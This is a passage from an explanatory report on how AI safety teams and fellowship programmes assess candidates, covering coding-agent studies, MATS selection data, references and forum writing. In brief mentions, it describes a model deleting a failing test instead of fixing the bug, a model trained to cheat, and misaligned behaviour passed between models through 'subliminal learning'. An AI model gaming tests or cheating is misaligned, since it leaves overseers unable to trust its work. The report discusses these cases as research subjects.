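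Data from real use also suggests that knowing the field still helps when an agent writes the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This is only a correlation, and experts may give the agent bigger tasks.

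Agents can also leave people ignorant of their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood the code less well and were poorly prepared to extend it on their own. Pasting in prompts and accepting edits automatically were associated with lower understanding. Building a student website is very different from training a model, but the same danger exists in both. A researcher who doesn't know how the grading software works has no reason to suspect the cut-off answers.

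### Whether agents help juniors or seniors more

Before coding agents, the evidence suggested that AI tools helped junior developers most. In a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, AI assistants raised output by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the benefit, and seniors who knew their code well got little or none, according to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that this trial and others like it tested tools that complete lines of code or answer questions. Those tools mostly supply knowledge that juniors lack. An agent writes the code for everyone and leaves people to judge the result, which is a good reason to expect seniors to gain more.

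The 2026 evidence on agents is thinner and more mixed. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review, tentatively interprets Anthropic's data as a sign of a two-track market, in which experienced engineers pull further ahead while newcomers let agents do the work and underperform. It describes a possible trend rather than a measured gap.

Rieseberg argues the opposite, that new engineers can now outpace veterans because building things takes so little effort. His example, according to TechSpot, is two fairly new Anthropic engineers who built a graphical interface for Claude Code in a weekend. A public version followed about eight days later. Two people whom Anthropic chose to hire are weak evidence about juniors in general, and Anthropic sells the tool. One senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) agreed that some seniors may steer AI worse than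 juniors who started their careers with it. Other seniors in that study saw their advantage outside coding, in setting a team's direction, and also in making small changes that are less likely to break things.

Much of the skill may come from practice with agents rather than years in the job. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company tried agents on two days, and their solutions were worse than those written without AI. Inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, the gap had narrowed in code quality and readability but mostly remained in whether the code worked. Two days is too short to show how far a determined beginner could get in two months.

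*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study of the group, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents had roughly 24% more code changes accepted into the company's software than they otherwise would have. Whether they kept using the agents depended more on how much they already coded than on demographics. The researchers acknowledge that more accepted changes don't necessarily mean more valuable work, and a safety team would care more about whether an engineer's experiments were right.

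Together, these studies suggest that agents widen the gap between people who can judge code and people who can't. Senior engineers are more likely to be able to judge it, but a junior who knows the subject and checks the output carefully can too. This would make years of experience a worse hiring signal than it used to be, and an hour of watching someone work with an agent a better one.

### Whether a doctorate teaches engineering

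One argument against a PhD as engineering training is that doctoral students often write code alone, for one paper, and abandon it once the paper is out. Nobody reviews the code, and it only has to work on one set of machines. Students may never have to change a system that hundreds of other people depend on, which is routine at a company. Those in small research groups may also be slower to adopt new tools because they have few colleagues to copy. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers had about three times the odds of trying a coding agent when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it.

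People can become very good engineers without a doctorate. Hume writes that several of his team's best performers came straight from undergraduate study, and that the take-home test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them despite their short CVs. But his team works on making programs run faster, and someone who is superb at that might still design a bad experiment.

A doctorate can teach the parts of engineering that are gaining value. A student who trains models for four years will see many runs crash and many exciting results turn out to be wrong when someone checks them. A good supervisor asks why the comparison is fair and what else could explain the result, and asking those questions would have exposed both bugs in the honesty experiment. Some doctoral students also maintain software that other groups use, so they get code review and complaints from users outside their group. If Exponent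 is right that OpenAI's interviews cover statistics and information theory, graduate study should help with those too.

Both arguments rest on what doctoral students typically do rather than on measurements of how well they code. The reply is probably stronger than it was five years ago, because agents now do much of the programming that doctoral students never practised. It is more convincing for Google DeepMind's interviews than for Anthropic's timed rounds without AI, which still favour people who write code every day. How much engineering a student learns also depends on who does the debugging. Ana, the invented student with two NeurIPS papers, relied on a labmate to get her experiments running, so she could finish her doctorate without learning much engineering.

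## Mentorship programmes and the weight of a known reference

A one-hour interview would show a safety team that Ana, the invented student with two NeurIPS papers, writes weak code, but the team might never learn that a labmate got her experiments running. Anyone who had worked with her for three months would know that, as well as whether she notices when a result looks wrong and how much help she needs to choose the next step. AI safety employers seem to value this kind of knowledge more than anything on a CV, and newcomers now usually find a referee who has it through a mentorship programme.

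### Why employers trust people they know

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government. It concluded that what matters most in hiring is having worked directly with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has. It ranked this above credentials, interviews and even publications.

The main reason is a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, however much money the organisation has. If a research lead has time for four people and one turns out to need help every day, the other three get less supervision and the lead has less time for research. So a manager in that position will often choose someone a colleague has seen work independently over a promising stranger.

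Some of the larger organisations, however, told MATS that they had enough supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. That seems more typical of a big company than a ten-person nonprofit, so the shortage of supervisors may explain less about hiring at Google DeepMind than across the field as a whole.

A reference also has to come from someone whose praise the employer knows how to interpret. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". As an invented example, suppose one applicant in ten would do very well in the job, and a professor praises 95% of those applicants and 90% of the rest. The professor's praise then raises an applicant's chance of doing very well from 10% to about 10.5%, which is too small a change to help the employer. If a mentor strongly endorses 60% of the applicants who would do very well and 10%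 of the others, the endorsement raises that chance from 10% to 40%.

The mentor's recommendation carries more weight because the mentor doesn't recommend everyone and the employer has seen how earlier recommendations turned out. Most professors, however honest, have no such history with a safety team. A professor who regularly works with one could have that history, so a doctoral student with such a supervisor isn't at a disadvantage.

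MATS chose the interviewees itself and describes its findings as impressions, not a quantitative study. It also has an interest in the answer, since a reference from a known mentor is one of the main things its programme provides. The interviews are still evidence of what employers rely on, but there is much less data on whether references predict good work.

### What other surveys add

MATS had carried out 31 similar interviews in early 2024. Safety teams at the big AI companies then mostly wanted experienced people who could work through a backlog of experiments. MATS calls these people "iterators", roughly what other researchers call research contributors. There was little demand for "connectors", who come up with new research agendas, because a typical small organisation already had one as its founder.

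In late 2025, employers still preferred iterators but expected that to change. MATS reports that, within two to five years, organisations expect to need fewer junior people who mainly run experiments, because AI will do more of that work. They expect to need more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years.

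Part of the argument is that senior engineers are better than juniors at judging an agent's code. Published studies of coding agents are more divided on this than the interviewees were.

The forecast is hard to assess. Hiring managers know what they need this year but have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that they had pointed in the right direction.

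At least one company, Anthropic, is acting as if the forecast is right. In November 2026 it was taking applications for a Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and very senior engineers. It said the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters increasingly as models improve. Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly double the rate for Anthropic's fellows. But Anthropic is still recruiting fellows, so there is clearly still demand for less experienced people.

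*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives advice that sounds rather different. Barnes, who works at the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, worked with a colleague to survey 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The leaders strongly recommended doing work in public, taking courses or fellowships, and getting to know people at events.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled because MATS asked what settles a hiring decision, while 80,000 Hours asked how someone can become worth hiring. Someone with no contacts in the field can't get a trusted reference on demand, but they can publish a project that persuades a researcher to work with them.

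The 80,000 Hours survey is also less useful than the MATS interviews for someone who wants to join an alignment team. Several leaders said that a short course or fellowship gives talented people enough knowledge of AI to be hired, except for technical research jobs. The people they found hardest to recruit included chiefs of staff, policy specialists and Mandarin speakers.

### How the programmes choose people

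MATS (2026) gives the most detailed account of how MATS selects people. It is an unsigned collection of 31 analyses from May 2026, apparently prepared to help plan the autumn round. Its text sometimes contradicts its tables, so the tables are the safer guide, but MATS's published, signed reports are more reliable than either.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and AI-graded scores narrowed the field to roughly 600. Those 600 applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

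For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. Technical execution combined machine learning engineering, software engineering and maths. Ben, the invented engineer who has never published, could earn at most 2.8 points out of 10 for his engineering, so he would do badly unless he could also show some research.

MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' work. A score of 9 out of 10 for research in an unrelated field would fall to 5.4, lowering the total by 1.8 points. Raising a software engineering score from 5 to 10 would recover only about half a point.

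Mentors didn't all follow this formula when they ranked people. Interpretability mentors favoured maths and research skills, while oversight and control mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills. Ben should apply to the oversight and control mentors.

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot. In its launch notice, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, starting in March 2025, and aimed mainly to recruit mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety. It wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The programme now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people.

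Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about whether they can do research. They must, however, be fluent in Python. According to the posting for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic checks the application and references, runs technical assessments and interviews, and ends with a research discussion.

Mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. Fellows mostly work with public models and tools, so a mentor sees how they do research but not how well they work in Anthropic's enormous codebase. Employers told MATS that working in a large codebase was one of the skills newcomers lacked.

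OpenAI started later, announcing a pilot Safety Fellowship in April 2026 that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI prioritises research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials, and welcomes social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists. Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and computing support, but no access to internal systems. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The first cohort hasn't finished, so it is too early to know how many fellows OpenAI will hire.

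Both companies want references with the application. A newcomer therefore needs one reference to get the placement that provides a better one.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

Many programmes and employers use timed coding tests, and MATS has checked whether its own was any good. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took the same test on CodeSignal, a platform Anthropic also uses for interviews.

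The test predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

But the scores didn't predict how mentors rated people during the programme. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows, so any one figure could be quite far off. Their average is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so a strong positive relationship among the admitted fellows looks very unlikely.

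Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as excellent research, that would raise their rating. Comparing them with strong coders who had less impressive research could easily hide a real benefit from coding. The test might also be good at screening out people who can't program at all, whom mentors never rated. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the same problem with a take-home test, and notes that correlations across all applicants would probably be higher.

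The result suggests that MATS learns very little from a few more points on a timed test once applicants are reasonably good. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The rest of the application wasn't much better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publications and research independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings across the three cohorts. If they explained 100%, MATS could calculate every fellow's rating in advance. (The text puts the share below 25% in every cohort, which the table contradicts twice.)

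Even these percentages are too high, because with so few fellows a formula can fit the data partly by luck. Five random numbers per person would explain about 9% of the variance in the earliest cohort, so the 8% there is no better than chance. The two later cohorts had about nine items, which would explain something like 15% by luck, so there is probably some real signal in those results, but not a lot.

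No single item, including the applicant's level of education, strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. According to the overview, the reviewers' score for publications was the most consistent predictor, although it wasn't available for every cohort. This is weak evidence about doctorates, since it compares only people who had already been selected. Still, a fellow's degree evidently did little to help MATS predict how a mentor would rate them.

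### Whether references do better

Applicants' references were clearly linked to whether they got in. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. They ranked 11.3% of applicants who had an academic referee in AI or machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those who didn't.

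Part of that gap is misleading because more than 400 applicants had no recorded references, often because they dropped out or failed before the reference stage, and almost none of them were ranked. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the final stage, having a safety referee gave an AUC of only 0.57, not much better than chance.

Only one cohort has data on whether the type of referee also predicts performance. In MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the other 54. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. The groups are too small for either gap to mean much. Once the analysis took reviewers' scores into account, having a safety referee did not improve the prediction of fellows' ratings.

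This seems to count against the claim that a trusted reference is the best signal, but it doesn't really test that claim, because the data only include where the referee works, not what the referee wrote. An employer who trusts a mentor cares whether the mentor wrote "hire her immediately" or "she was fine", and both would count the same here. A proper test would compare what mentors wrote about people with how those people did in their next job.

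MATS asks mentors to rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in these four ratings. Mentors seem to form one overall impression and mark everything accordingly. Employers told MATS that they would like standard evaluations from mentors, with separate marks for qualities like research taste, speed and independence, but these marks may contain less information than they appear to.

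Employers also disagree about how long they need to watch someone. Some find three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people, though each trial would produce less research. Four weeks seems a poor length for finding independent researchers if three months is too short, but it should be enough to identify people who are clearly unsuitable.

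### What fellows produce and where they go

Some of the research is excellent. In one project, Anthropic fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those sequences. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, and it could pass on misaligned behaviour too. Another group of fellows worked on Petri, a model-auditing tool that Anthropic has released publicly.

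The typical output is more modest. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 68% of the 72 who replied had published alignment research during or after the programme. Their most common publication was a LessWrong post.

In the same survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Their highest degrees were a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%, so most of them had entered the field without a doctorate. (A few were still studying for one.)

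However, only 46% of alumni replied. The true share could be anywhere from about 23%, if none of the others were working or interning on alignment, to 77%, if all of them were. It is presumably somewhere in between, but people with good news are more likely to answer a survey about their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is publicly known about hiring in the field, cites a higher figure from MATS: 80% of pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. The review also warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most programmes do.

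Anthropic's figures are more useful to someone who wants to work at one of the three companies, but Anthropic has reported them in different ways.

| Source | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Posting with a January 2026 deadline | Over 80% produced papers in previous cohorts | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Posting for the July 2026 cohort | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
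| Programme page, November 2026 | Over 65% of all fellows published work | Over 35% from past cohorts joined full-time |

Some fellows turn down offers, so fewer join than receive one. If 40 out of 100 fellows get offers and five decline, the offer rate is 40% and the conversion rate, the share who join, is 35%. The fall from "over 40%" to "over 35%" therefore needn't mean that fellows' chances got worse. The range in Anthropic's posting for the July cohort probably reflects differences between cohorts, and its lower end is a realistic possibility for a future applicant.

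The drop in papers is a bit more informative. The 80% figure first described previous cohorts in general and later only "one of our earlier cohorts", which suggests that some cohorts did worse. But the newest figure covers everyone who has taken part, possibly including people still writing up their results.

MATS found that the frontier companies separate research roles, which test new safety ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into products. They fill most implementation roles with engineers who already work there and know the systems. A fellow who has spent a four-month placement working on an open model therefore seems to have a much better chance of a research role than an implementation role.

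### Why a conversion rate is not an effect

Over 35% of fellows joined Anthropic, but a student considering the programme can't take that as their own chance, because the figure covers only people who were admitted. It also doesn't measure how much the programme helped them get hired.

A programme's conversion rate doesn't show how many people were hired because of it. Suppose 100 people complete a programme and the company hires 35 of them, a conversion rate of 35%. If the programme picked such strong people that the company would have hired 30 of those 35 anyway, it made a difference to five. But it made a difference to 30 if the company would otherwise have hired only five.

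The strongest applicants are the most likely to get in, so some of them would surely have found safety jobs without the programme. A fair comparison would follow people who only just got in and people who only just missed out, since the two groups should be very similar at the start. MATS could do this with its waiting list. If 40% of the narrow admits and 30% of the near misses had safety jobs two years later, the programme's effect on people near the cut-off would be about ten percentage points. The effect might be different for the strongest applicants, who have other options.

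Without such a comparison, the best available evidence is what participants believe. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. Respondents could answer "possibly" without much confidence, and people are not very good at imagining what they would otherwise have done with those months. One respondent thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

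Mentors' opinions have the same limitation. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told MATS that 77% of the scholars they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get an offer from a safety team. Nobody recorded these mentors' estimates on the first day for comparison.

In a 2025 survey of alumni, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. References ranked lower than the employers' comments would suggest, but alumni rarely hear what a mentor says about them in private, so they may underestimate how much a reference helped.

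For an individual applicant, it doesn't matter much whether a programme helps by teaching her or by getting her noticed. A fellow might learn nothing in four months but impress a respected mentor, whose recommendation gets her a job she wouldn't otherwise have got. The difference matters more to the field, because if the number of jobs is fixed, her offer may just replace somebody else's.

### Insiders and people who can afford the risk

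A hiring system that relies on trusted references puts outsiders at a disadvantage because they don't have any. Someone at Berkeley can meet a safety researcher at a seminar and end up helping with a project, which is harder for an equally able engineer in Nairobi or Kansas. Building up a good application also takes months of unpaid evenings, which people with children or a second job can less easily spare. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Some of them were presumably just very keen, but working unpaid is also easier for people with savings.

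The programmes' defenders can reply that the programmes solve this problem. Before they existed, a newcomer had to know a safety researcher already to get a reference from one, but now anyone can apply. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded programmes for people outside the usual routes, most of which explicitly don't require a PhD or earlier papers. The pay is also good. Anthropic pays fellows in the US $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, and adds around $15,000 a month for computing.

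The MATS data weakly support this reply. If reviewers were admitting insiders on weaker merit, fellows with referees at safety organisations should have done worse than the others once they arrived, but they did slightly better. The support is weak because the ratings partly measure knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, where insiders have an advantage, and because mentors may like people from their own circle.

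On balance, the reply works for the placement itself but not for what comes before and after it. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must live in the US, the UK or Canada during the programme. The engineer in Nairobi can apply, but she would have to obtain permission to work in one of those countries herself, however good she is. Somebody who leaves a permanent job for a four-month placement also has no guarantee of another permanent job afterwards. One MATS alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

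Luck also plays a large part. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, yet many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each one, and the MATS analysis suggests that even careful reviewers can't rank good applicants precisely. Many programmes also take fewer people than they have room for. In one MATS round, some mentors accepted fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, and the programme ended up with 77 instead of the 80 it wanted.

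A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to safety research. Programmes that look alike can select for different things, so it makes sense to apply to several, and to reapply after a rejection. Returning applicants to MATS did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. Some of that is probably because more determined and promising people tend to reapply, but a person loses far less by applying again than by giving up a good career because of one hurried review.

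## Forum posts, open code and evidence of motivation

Anyone can publish an experiment online without first getting into a programme or finding a referee. Someone who hires for a safety team may read it, and a good write-up can show them that the author is able to do research. It can also show that the author worries about severe risks from AI, which Google DeepMind's safety team explicitly looks for.

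### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI where anyone can post. The team that runs it launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a smaller site for research on aligning very powerful AI. In its first three years, several hundred researchers wrote about 2,000 posts there, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Only 50 to 100 people were full members, who could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum.

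Everyone else's submissions appear on LessWrong immediately. The AI Alignment Forum then decides within three days whether to accept them and gives rejected authors at least a one-sentence reason.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had spent months co-writing summaries of 70 interpretability papers complained of being refused membership after a "long and opaque process". Without membership, the researcher couldn't answer comments on the forum's copy of the summaries. One of the people who set up the forum replied that almost every researcher they had consulted refused to join an open forum, because the quality of most open forums is so low.

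Speed is one reason to publish there. A paper submitted to NeurIPS in May gets a decision in September and appears at the conference in December, while a LessWrong post can be public the same afternoon. Many authors shorten the wait by putting a draft online before review, but they still have to write a full paper in the conference's format, whereas a post can consist of one odd result and a guess at the cause. The forum's rule of thumb is that anything worth mentioning to a colleague in the lab is welcome.

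The forum's readership probably matters more to a job-seeker than its speed. Its beginners' reading list includes a series of posts by Rohin Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's safety team. Google DeepMind also advertised the team's July 2026 vacancies on the Alignment Forum and took questions in the comments, but asked people not to email team members individually.

### What an employer can learn from a post

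Forum readers choose what to read, unlike conference reviewers, who have to read the papers they are assigned. One post may get forty comments, some from people who have tried the same experiment, while another gets none. Some readers also vote for conclusions they like, so a high score is weak evidence that a post is right. A low score may only mean that few people saw the post.

An employer can learn more by reading the post and the comments. Suppose Ben, the invented engineer with no publications, runs a small version of the honesty experiment described earlier and reports that the model that learned to cheat is four percentage points less honest. A commenter asks whether the software cut off any long answers. Ben checks, finds that it did, and corrects the post. The difference in honesty has disappeared, but an employer can see that Ben designed an experiment, took criticism and admitted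 a mistake. If a conference reviewer had asked the same question, Ben might have withdrawn the paper, and no employer would have seen the experiment or the correction.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says he values that kind of honesty. In his 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, he says he often thinks well of people who release careful negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are. He also told 80,000 Hours that experienced researchers, who often make the hiring decisions, can usually spot a paper that is all hype. A post that exaggerates its results can therefore hurt its author's chances of being hired.

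Nanda says researchers in his field care less about peer review than those in most academic subfields. He still recommends turning a good blog post into a paper, because it takes little extra effort and outsiders can more easily recognise a paper as research. A conference paper takes a fair bit more work, but he thinks it can be a good aim for someone who needs credentials.

Good prose is weaker evidence of clear thinking now that AI can help write it. LessWrong once banned first-time writers from using any AI-generated text, and later revised its policy. In the comments on the update, someone who had written several widely read posts said that AI had helped substantially with them. Those posts may still have been excellent, but an employer should give more weight to the experiment and the author's answers to critics than to the writing. An interviewer can also ask the author to explain the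 work without notes.

### What open code adds

Employers can run code, so it is easier to check than an argument. When strangers email Nanda for help, a big contribution to a useful open-source library interests him more than membership of a particular lab. He also hires people, but he wasn't talking about job applications.

An example from outside AI safety shows what open code can prove. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released the code for a small language model and challenged others to train it as simply and efficiently as possible. Keller Jordan and others responded with Muon, a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Researchers had spent a decade publishing proposed replacements for the standard optimizer, Adam. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More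 Efficient* (2026), calls these attempts a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

Those algorithms had papers, while Muon had code that anyone could run on the same task as its rivals, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. Jordan is now a researcher at OpenAI. Muon probably helped him get the job, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

Few safety projects have such a clear score. A tool for testing whether models lie may run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The evidence is stronger if other researchers use the tool and its author has fixed the problems they reported.

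### From a post to a job

Anthropic encourages public work more directly than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It tells applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their resume. It doesn't say how much a blog post counts compared with a published paper.

Google DeepMind's job adverts on the Alignment Forum show that its safety team expects to find suitable people there, but not that the team favours applicants who post there. In its formal July 2026 advert for the team's research engineers in London, Google DeepMind asks for experience of working with research teams, among other things, but doesn't mention forum posts in the minimum or preferred qualifications.

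It is hard to find someone at one of the three companies who credits a particular post with getting them hired. The closest example is Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree. According to an 80,000 Hours profile, he left Anthropic after a few months and did independent research, which led to a spotlight paper at ICLR. When he recorded an interview for the AXRP podcast (2023), he was also making resources to help other people get into interpretability and was about to join DeepMind.

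He also once challenged himself to write a blog post every day for a month, which he says helped him produce a lot of the public material that built up the field. He doesn't say it got him the job, and his time at Anthropic and his ICLR paper are at least as likely to have done so. He attributes his success to "mostly luck". He entered a promising field when it was tiny, so he quickly became one of its most experienced people. A newcomer in 2026 faces far more competition.

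Stories like this are also subject to survivorship bias, because podcast hosts rarely interview people who wrote for a year without getting hired. If 1,000 people published safety posts in a year and ten of them got jobs at the three companies, all ten might truthfully say that a post helped. Someone who heard only from those ten would greatly overestimate the chance of getting hired this way, which was 1%.

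The career coach jenba, who has advised more than 70 people trying to change careers, writes in *jenba's quick takes* that disappointment after repeated rejections is common. She blames organisations that claim to be desperate for talent and then turn out to be very picky.

Writing up a project is still sensible, because it takes little extra effort once the work is done. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an older set of interviews with eleven people in the field, warns about survivorship bias but advises newcomers to end every project with something they can show, such as a well-written blog post or a usable code repository. Even if no employer reads the result, it can go into an application for a mentorship programme.

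### Showing concern about the risk

Public work can show a candidate's ability without showing whether they worry about AI, as with a brilliant post about making models run faster. A heartfelt essay about human extinction shows concern but may be very weak evidence of ability. A careful experiment on whether models deceive their overseers is evidence of both, although some people study deception simply because it is interesting.

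Farquhar and Shah (2026) explain in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that mission alignment, the first quality on their team's list, can be especially hard to judge from a CV. Applicants whose previous jobs didn't clearly involve extreme risks from AI therefore need to include a note explaining why they want to switch. The note should use "simple blunt language", and real reasons do much better than "corporate waffle".

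Ben could write that he once watched a model delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, that this worried him, and that he has spent his weekends since then measuring how often it happens. That would give the reader a motive and something to check. It would also be better than writing that he is "passionate about responsible innovation", which thousands of other applicants could write too.

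Anthropic's interviewers also ask technical candidates what motivates them. The company's principles include putting the mission first, though its mission is broader than the Google DeepMind team's because it covers the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

### Whether employers should select on belief

Both companies argue that shared beliefs help people work together. Farquhar and Shah say their team can coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to, because its members share a mission. Anthropic says a shared purpose lets its staff act quickly and trust each other. This is plausible for a small team. If half its members doubted that advanced AI could be catastrophic, they might argue about it every time they chose a project.

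Belief might also help teams keep researchers. A good safety researcher can usually find well-paid work on AI products, but one who cares about the risk has a reason to stay when the research gets dull. The same belief can also make people leave. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation Stanciuc reported left while warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

Effort is probably the best reason of the three. Safety research is hard to supervise because a manager often can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the researcher stopped looking too early. People who want to know whether a safeguard works are more likely to keep checking after the result looks good enough to publish.

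The main objection is that hiring people for their beliefs narrows the range of views on a team, which can damage the research. One of the two bugs in the honesty experiment hid any effect of cheating, and the other created a false effect. Someone convinced that models are dangerous would probably search hard for the first bug and be less suspicious of the second. A sceptic would probably do the opposite, so a team with both kinds of people has a better chance of finding both bugs.

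Farquhar and Shah describe their team's distinctive approach, including its focus on much more capable future systems, partly to attract people who are enthusiastic about that approach. They admit that this focus has probably made the team late to useful opportunities with present systems.

Selecting on belief can also shut out academics. A professor who has studied unreliable models for ten years may have excellent ideas about safety and still think that AGI is a distant prospect. Her papers don't discuss AGI, while people who spend time on LessWrong learn how to talk about its risks. All eleven researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher* were at least familiar with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or with the rationality community around LessWrong, and most were active in one or the other. The sample is small and unrepresentative,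 but selecting on belief could easily favor people who belong to the right social circle.

Applicants can also fake belief. A dishonest applicant can have an AI model write two blunt paragraphs about extinction and look more committed than an honest one who admits to doubts. Two years of public posts and arguments are much harder to fake, so forum writing is better evidence of motivation than a cover note, though it favors people who had the time to do it.

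The criterion is arguably looser than it sounds. Farquhar and Shah say their team disagrees significantly about the details and the best plan, and that any member can raise an objection and be heard. They want people who accept that AGI *might* come soon and that the risks are *potentially* existential. Taken literally, this would include a professor who sees only a 10% chance of AGI within ten years but considers that enough to act on. Researchers who reject even this can look at other safety jobs, such as the OpenAI role that welcomes people who have only recently decided that safety matters.

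These replies deal fairly well with the worry about academics, if the people reading the applications are as open-minded as the wording suggests. They are less convincing about the range of views. A team can argue constantly about methods while nobody in it doubts that the problem is real. This matters particularly for Google DeepMind's team, because it sees its role mainly as producing evidence to settle factual disagreements about AI, along with better safety techniques. Sceptics may discount evidence of danger from a team that chose its members partly for believing in the danger. The team could reduce this problem by asking outside sceptics to check its most alarming results.

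### Where forum writing counts for little

A university hiring committee would give Ben's post almost no weight, and many of the academics who write recommendation letters for faculty candidates have never read the Alignment Forum. Someone who wants to keep the option of a faculty job should therefore turn their best posts into papers.

A new journal, *An Alignment Journal*, may eventually make this easier. Its March 2026 announcement promises rapid peer review for foundational alignment research that existing venues serve badly. The organisers plan to pay reviewers and have one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. They also want to bring together academics, company researchers and independents, and to help outsiders recognise the best work. It will take years to find out whether hiring committees respect the journal.

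Forum posts also do little to help engineers get jobs working close to a company's products. Nanda warns that most companies require much stronger engineering than independent research does, because people have to work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of others. A post about an experiment run in a single notebook can't show that someone can do this.

Google DeepMind's safety team has a small engineering group, led by Vikrant Varma, that works solely on speeding up everyone else's research. Nanda says a fast engineer who is comfortable with complicated systems could make a big difference there even with almost no knowledge of research or machine learning, especially if they already work at Google.

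## What a publication record shows and what it leaves out

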